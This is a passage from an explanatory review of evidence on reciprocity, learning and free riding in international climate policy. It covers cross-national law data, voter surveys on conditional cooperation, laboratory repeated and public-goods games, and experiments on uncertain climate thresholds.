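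In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) studied laws rather than promises, using records from 199 countries and the EU between 1990 and 2024. Melnick found that countries were more likely to pass climate laws after a year in which others had passed many. A doubling of laws elsewhere was associated with an increase of about 19 percentage points in a country's chance of passing at least one law the next year. The average chance was 34%. Indexes of policy strictness gave similar results. In one, which scores 49 countries and the EU from 0 to 10, a one-point rise in the others' average was associated with a 0.84-point rise in a country's own score.

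Melnick does not claim that these correlations are causal, and they may not be. In any given year, the number of laws passed by "all other countries" is almost the same whether the country left out is Brazil or Belgium, so the comparison is mostly between years. Anything that pushes many governments to act for several years running will therefore make them look as if they are responding to one another. Melnick allowed for a steady trend in each country, but that does not capture a sudden change that affects them all.

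In a sharper test, Melnick compared the climate laws other countries passed before and after two American elections. After Biden's victory in 2020, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by 7 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. After Trump's victory in 2016, it fell by 2 points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither result suggests that other countries make up for American inaction. Reciprocity predicts the rise, but it also predicts a clear fall after 2016, which Melnick did not find.

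The 2020 estimate also draws on months up to four years from the election, though it gives the nearest months the most weight. Those years included the pandemic, the recovery spending and the deadline for new targets at Glasgow. Melnick's result holds up with controls for calendar months and country trends, but it is still difficult to separate Biden's effect from the effects of other events of the period.

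*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* divides the emissions cuts that the rest of the world has pledged under the Paris Agreement by those the United States has pledged. The ratio ranges from 2.5 to 10.8, and is highest around mid-century, when the American share of emissions will be smaller. The paper suggests that American policy may lead other countries to make cuts. But the ratio can't show whether any country was responding to another. If the United States pledges a billion tons and everyone else pledges 2.5 billion, the ratio is 2.5 even if the others would have pledged the same amount without the American pledge.

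### Why imitation can look like reciprocity

Melnick attributes the correlations to learning. Governments don't know whether switching to clean energy will pay off economically, so when one spends heavily on it, others infer that it has favourable information about the returns. Suppose a government values another unit of abatement at 3. After its neighbour abates, a further unit does less for the climate, so the value falls to 2. But the neighbour's confidence also raises the government's estimate of the economic returns by 2, so it now values the unit at 4 and abates more. Melnick's model includes both free riding and learning, and governments' policies rise and fall together if learning has the stronger effect.

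Melnick finds that countries tend to adopt stricter climate policies when their publics give climate change a high priority and when climate experts in other countries are more optimistic. Both findings are consistent with learning, but the first is weak evidence for it, because voters who care about the climate would probably get stricter policies under almost any theory.

Reciprocity and learning imply different responses to defection. A state that cooperates only because others do should cut back when a large state stops, even if solar power is still cheap. A state that has copied a successful policy has no reason to abandon it unless the defection gives it new information about the returns. Japan, for example, can learn very little about the cost of solar panels from Trump's opinion of climate science. This may be why the 2016 election had no clear effect, although one would also expect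 a weak response if most governments were following their own interests all along.

Countries can also change their climate policies at the same time without reacting to one another. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, which made stronger targets cheaper nearly everywhere. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices in 2022, many European governments sped up their plans for renewable energy in the same few months. A summit deadline can lead dozens of governments to publish their targets at once.

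A better test would compare countries closely tied to a defector with similar countries that are not, after a departure that few expected. If reciprocity matters, the closely tied countries should reduce their own climate efforts more, even though all face the same world prices for solar panels and gas. Canada's weak target for 2035 is the kind of result that would support reciprocity, but it is only one country. The American exits are also hard to use for this test, because the elections that led to them brought new tariffs and other disputes with the same trading partners.

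## What voters and experimental subjects do

Governments that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement did little to punish those that left, and the diplomatic record does not show whether they were unable or unwilling. Researchers have therefore studied individuals. In a democracy, a threat to retaliate is credible only if voters would tolerate the retaliation, and researchers can ask voters about this in surveys. In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the payoffs, the discount factor and what each player can see, all of which are unknown in diplomacy, and then count how often people depart from the model's prediction.

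### Would voters retaliate?

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) draws on two international polls that together covered 26 countries. The first, from 2009, asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether to do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. An average of 79% chose to do as much as possible, ranging from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal. The second poll, in 16 countries, asked whether the respondent's country should limit its emissions if the others reached an agreement at the Copenhagen summit, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they did not. An average of 86% answered yes to both questions, while 8% wanted to act only if others did and 3% only if others failed to agree.

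The percentages depend on the wording. In one poll 61% of Turks favoured acting regardless, and in the other 87% did. Favouring action is also easy when the question doesn't mention a price. Tingley and Tomz checked this in the second poll and found at least as much support for unconditional action among people who expected energy prices to rise as among those who did not, though people can expect higher prices without agreeing to pay a particular sum.

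They then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' fossil fuel use to a large decrease. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large American cut. The average was 53 if other countries carried on as before, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. The average did not fall if other countries burned more. After a small foreign increase, 7% of respondents wanted the United States to do less than before, but 9% wanted it to do more.

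These Americans would follow other countries' emission cuts but would not pollute in response to other countries' pollution. By the standard of Tit for Tat, they cooperate too much after a defection, which removes the threat of retaliation that the theory relies on. A foreign government that knew American opinion would have little reason to fear retaliation in kind. Tingley and Tomz suggest that some respondents may have worried about local smog or future generations, which are reasons to cut emissions whatever other countries do.

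Respondents were much readier to punish a country by cutting off trade than by burning more fossil fuels themselves. In another scenario, a country had said it would reduce its use of fossil fuels but had greatly increased it instead. Only 3% wanted the United States to burn more in response, while 48% wanted to criticise the country publicly and 37% wanted to cut off trade. Among other respondents, who read that the country had promised the reduction in a treaty, 59% favoured criticism and 51% favoured cutting off trade. The higher figures for the treaty group support Axelrod and Keohane's view that institutions help by defining what counts as a violation. The preference for cutting off trade over burning more fuel suggests that extrinsic reciprocity would be more credible than intrinsic reciprocity.

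The sample was more liberal than the country, with 53% Democrats and 25% Republicans. The scenario mentioned that the offender traded heavily with the United States, but it did not name the offender or specify the cost of losing that trade. Voters elsewhere might also feel differently about cutting off trade with the United States.

### Does it matter whether others act?

Other surveys find that people do care what foreign governments do. For *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), Bechtel and Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about hypothetical climate agreements that varied in cost, membership and enforcement. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries. One set of changes to an agreement's design raised American support from 29% to 47%.

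A preference for wide membership may not reflect reciprocity, because someone who cares only about the climate would also prefer an agreement with 160 countries to one with 20. Tingley and Tomz reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the wider agreement by about the same margin however much it would cost their household. If people mainly feared paying while others did not, the margin should have grown with the cost.

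Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, ran a more direct test with 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain. Everyone judged a carbon tax in their own country, but a random half read that other major economies would introduce one too. Support was 53% if the country acted alone and 59% if others joined. Respondents also thought that joint action would do more for the environment and share the costs more fairly. When they read that the tax would prevent only a little of the damage from climate change, other countries' participation made almost no difference. This suggests that beliefs about effectiveness explain part of the result, although participation still raised support among people who read that the tax would prevent most of the damage.

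Six percentage points can matter even if most people ignore what other countries do. Suppose that 48% of voters want a carbon tax whatever happens abroad, 41% oppose it whatever happens, and 11% want it only if other countries have one. Then 89% of voters have unconditional views, as in the polls that Tingley and Tomz used, but the other 11% give the tax a majority if other countries join, raising support from 48% to 59%.

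In a second experiment in the same study, respondents, including Americans this time, were less likely to support a joint policy if it imposed higher costs on other countries. The effect was about a third as large as that of higher costs at home. Simple free riding does not predict this, because a free rider should be pleased when other countries pay more. Bechtel and colleagues suggest that people may feel sorry for foreigners who have to pay, or may expect pressure to pay as much themselves.

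### Promises with conditions attached

Many governments make part of their climate pledge conditional on what others do. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger 2023) tests how the public reacts to such pledges, using October 2021 data from at least 1,000 respondents in each of ten large emitting countries.

In the first of their three experiments, the researchers asked respondents how much their country should promise to cut its emissions by 2030. Respondents later learned of another country's hypothetical pledge, set relative to their own first answer, and answered again. Someone who had said 40%, for example, might see a foreign pledge of 30%, 40% or 50%, or one of 30% or 40% that would rise by 10 points if other countries agreed to the same.

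Only the unconditional foreign pledge above the respondent's own figure raised the cut people wanted at home, and only slightly. Compared with a foreign pledge of 40%, a pledge of 30% lowered the cut they wanted, and so did a pledge of 30% plus a conditional 10 percentage points, although that could also total 40%.

People in this experiment did respond to foreign shortfalls, unlike the Americans in the earlier survey. Whether respondents considered the foreign country similar to their own made no consistent difference. The results of the two studies may differ because they asked different questions. Few people have a firm view on whether their country should cut emissions by 35% or 40%, and they may move towards any figure they have just seen. In that case the result reflects uncertainty about the right number rather than a wish to retaliate, but the experiment cannot separate these two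 explanations.

The second experiment asked which of two developing countries should have priority for climate aid. Respondents generally preferred countries that promised their cuts unconditionally to countries that offered the same total conditionally, even though donors' money would buy an extra cut under a conditional offer. They favoured a conditional offer only if it came on top of a large unconditional one, which few developing countries make. Aklin and colleagues think a mostly conditional pledge may make a government look unserious.

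In the third experiment, people chose between pledges for their own country after reading that the world needed an average cut of 30% by 2030. They preferred an unconditional pledge when the total cut was small. For the largest cuts, they were about five percentage points more likely to choose a pledge if the last 10 percentage points of the cut depended on other countries.

This last result could reconcile the surveys. People seem willing to do what they regard as their country's share without waiting for others, but want reciprocity for anything beyond it. They therefore cooperate more than a model of conditional cooperation predicts at low levels of effort, and come closer to its predictions at high levels. Fairness is a likely cause, but respondents may have taken the researchers' figure of 30% as the fair share. It would be useful to know whether the preference for conditions starts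 at a different level of effort if people read a different figure, or none.

Other findings are mixed. According to Aklin and colleagues, a survey experiment found that reciprocity mattered to Norwegians and Swedes but had little support among Americans and Canadians. Another found some conditional cooperators among American adults but almost none among Chinese respondents.

### Repeated games in the laboratory

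Subjects cannot play an infinitely repeated game, so experimenters end the game at random. If the computer continues the game after each round with probability δ, then δ serves as the discount factor. With δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Subjects played the repeated game several times, usually with a new partner each time. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% where it could not.

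The theory correctly predicts that subjects cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but it fits the amount of cooperation poorly. When cooperation can be an equilibrium, about half the subjects still defect. That is too little cooperation if players are assumed to find the best available equilibrium, though the folk theorem does not imply that they will. When cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, the cooperation rate is 14%, slightly higher than the theory predicts. Confusion probably explains much of the excess, because the rate was 34% in the first game and fell as subjects gained experience.

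Doubt about the other player helps to explain the shortage of cooperation. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used in earlier sections, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. That result holds only if each player is certain that the other will use the grim trigger too. Suppose instead that the other player uses it with probability p and otherwise always defects. With δ = 0.75, a player who uses the grim trigger can expect 12p + 3(1 − p), and one who always defects can expect 8p + 4(1 − p). The grim trigger is the better choice if p is at least 0.2.

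| δ | Chance that the other player will cooperate, needed to make cooperation worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Cooperation is risk-dominant if it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, which here requires δ ≥ 0.6. In the pooled data for the seventh game, 56% of subjects cooperated where cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16% where it was not. Cooperation became common only where players needed very little confidence in each other. In one treatment with δ = 0.875 and a small penalty for cooperating with a defector, 86% cooperated. In another with δ = 0.75 and a very large penalty, almost nobody did, although cooperation was still an equilibrium.

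Experience also changes how much the future matters. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Subjects were also 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. States share one atmosphere and cannot practise by starting over. Governments may carry over habits from other treaties, but a first attempt at a new kind of agreement could look more like the first game than the fifteenth.

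Most subjects followed one of three strategies: always defecting, the grim trigger or Tit for Tat. Many players therefore retaliate in the laboratory, whereas most survey respondents say they would not let their country pollute more in retaliation. These findings are more consistent than they look, because retaliation in a two-player game, unlike extra pollution, harms no bystanders.

### Paying to punish

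In a public-goods game, a contribution benefits every player, including those who give nothing. In experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, each of four players had 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each of the four, so each token contributed cost the giver a net 0.6 and brought the group 1.6. Self-interested players who meet only once should give nothing.

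In repeated public goods games, people usually start by giving a substantial part of their tokens and then give less each round. In a 2001 study, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing whatever the others gave. In a group that contains both types, the conditional cooperators see others giving less and reduce their own contributions, so their intrinsic reciprocity spreads defection instead of deterring it.

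A targeted penalty works much better. In Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, players could pay one token to take three from a player of their choice. They never met the same people again, so they could not benefit later from punishing, and the standard model predicts that nobody will do it. Yet 84% punished at least once, mostly targeting players who had given less than average, and contributions rose over time. Players cooperated more than the model predicts, and anger at unfair behaviour seems to be the main cause. This is encouraging for the 1985 argument, because somebody has to be willing to punish at a loss to themselves.

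The result depends on punished players being unable to retaliate. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments, people became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the original kind of game in 16 cities and found that in some of them players also punished those who gave generously. A government that imposes a tariff on a polluter has to expect a tariff in return, so its situation is closer to the game in which cooperation broke down.

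### A danger point nobody can locate

Governments have long described the aim of climate policy as staying below a danger point, such as 2°C of warming. In theory, such a point can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

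If the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the tenth can bring the total to 150 by buying ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6, and so avoid losing €15. Contributing is therefore in that player's own interest, as long as the others do.

The incentives change if players know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200. Each chip beyond the hundredth then lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05), but it is worth €2 to the ten players together. Each player is better off leaving the purchase to somebody else, so the game is again a Prisoner's Dilemma.

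Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster in 18 cases out of 20, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. None of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold avoided it. Those groups still bought 77 to 80 chips on average, although the model predicts they would buy none. Over a third of the players bought exactly ten chips, probably the cheap ones. Ten cheap chips cost a player €0.50 after counting the player's own return and brought the other nine players €4.50 in total.

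Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution. When the threshold was known, keeping a pledge was not against the players' interests, and 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was unknown, keeping a pledge was against their interests, and most players broke theirs. Those groups pledged about 155 chips on average and delivered about half.

The Paris Agreement tries to improve on this by having countries review one another's pledges. In a 2016 experiment on pledge and review, Barrett and Dannenberg found that a review stage led players to announce more ambitious targets and pledges. It did little to raise their contributions, because public criticism was too weak a penalty to replace the missing threat.

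Better science might help by narrowing the range. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that collective action would succeed if the range was narrower than a certain width and fail if it was wider. In the chip game, that width is about 16 chips, the point at which one more chip is worth exactly €1 to its buyer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, give the results, with ten groups for each range.

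| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive if it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

The groups failed where the model predicted they would. In the narrowest range, where the model allows success, six groups in ten also failed, even though success was in their interest. A player who doubts that the others will buy enough has good reason to buy nothing.

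Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could help groups that began with a wide range of possible thresholds. Their 240 participants played for ten rounds in groups of six. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was within 10% of its expected value. These groups contributed sharply more, and disaster became less likely, though not reliably so. A warning that placed the threshold within 30% had no such effect.

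A real warning might also show that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 people who played online in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and everyone in a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining tokens.

When the threshold was known to be 100 tokens, all 25 groups reached it. When it was known to be 150, only 64% of groups did, although the model predicts success in both cases. Beliefs about others could explain this shortfall too. If the threshold is 150, each player's share is 30 tokens. Players who give 30 end up with 10 if the others do the same, and with 1 if they don't. A player who gives nothing causes the group to fail and keeps 4. If we treat the ten rounds as one decision, contributing is worthwhile only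 if the player thinks the others have at least a one in three chance of doing their share. For the lower threshold, a one in nine chance is enough.

Other groups at first expected a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens. They gave about as much as was best for the group, which was again well above what the model predicts for self-interested players. Some of these groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between 145 and 155. They gave much more afterwards, but only 36% reached 150. Among groups that had expected a threshold between 100 and 200 from the start, 28% reached 150, and the difference was not statistically significant. Learning the narrower range late was part of the problem, because a group could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds.

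### Joining and staying out

In the standard coalition model, only two or three states join a treaty. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested a similar prediction in 2009 with groups of four. Players decided whether to join an organisation that would make its members contribute everything, and it was set up only if everyone who had joined then agreed.

In one version each player had 20 tokens, and the pot paid 0.4 per token to everyone, as in Fehr and Gächter's game. If three join and go ahead, each member gets 24 and the outsider gets 44, ignoring any cost of running the organisation. If all four join, each gets 32. The fourth player does better by staying out, but the other three still gain by going ahead, since each would have only 20 without the organisation. The model therefore allows a stable organisation of three with one free rider.

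Many subjects voted against forming the organisation when somebody had stayed out, and organisations of all four players were common. Players thought it unfair to let an outsider benefit without contributing. Their refusal made staying out less attractive, so membership was higher than the model predicts. It also left some groups with no organisation when a smaller one would have made everyone better off.

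Governments behaved differently when they went ahead with Kyoto without the United States. They may have felt less strongly about fairness than the students did, or had other reasons to continue. In either case, a potential free rider could not assume the others would give up.

In another experiment, Nicholas Burger and Charles Kolstad found in 2009 that coalitions grew when the public good was worth more to each player. The standard model implies the opposite, that coalitions are smallest when there is most to gain. Subjects would behave as Burger and Kolstad observed if they cared about the group's gain as well as their own.

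### From students to governments

Players in these games decide only for themselves, with small sums of money and among equals, whereas a government decides for millions of people who disagree with one another. Domestic conflict over climate policy may matter more than anything other governments do. States are also very unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others with three rich players and three poor ones, whose contributions had to reach a known threshold. Groups were much more successful when players could announce how much they meant to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up for the poor. Unequal parties can therefore cooperate, but they have to talk about how much each will give, and the simplest games leave out that bargaining.

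The size of an effect in the laboratory depends on numbers the researchers picked. Nobody knows whether avoiding 2°C of warming would take half of what countries could spend or three-quarters of it, as Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge about their own thresholds. Comparisons between treatments are more reliable. In many designs, a wide range of possible thresholds has undermined cooperation. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, the harm was worst when players did not know the odds, which is probably closest to the situation of climate negotiators.

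Telling players that a game is about the climate may also affect how they play. Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their students that the experiment was related to the climate. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, described their game as climate protection and linked it to real purchases of carbon offsets. This makes the choice more realistic, but it also lets players' opinions about climate change, which the experimenter cannot control, influence their decisions.

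Survey respondents, by contrast, answer questions about the real issue, but their answers have no consequences for them. Even large samples can be narrow. For example, all of Aklin and colleagues' Indian respondents answered in English. Respondents also react to foreign policies that the researcher has just described to them, whereas most voters know little about other countries' pledges. Probably few of them would notice whether their government retaliated. The link between public opinion and policy is different in China, the largest emitter, so American or European attitudes are little help in predicting how it would respond to a defection.

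The few studies of experienced officials give no reason to think they are closer to the model's self-interested players. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues had 102 policy and business leaders, with an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy or policy strategy, play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept any positive amount. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public, and those with more experience tended to demand more. An official who would rather have no deal than an unfair one can threaten more credibly to walk away, but may also turn down a treaty that would have left the country better off.
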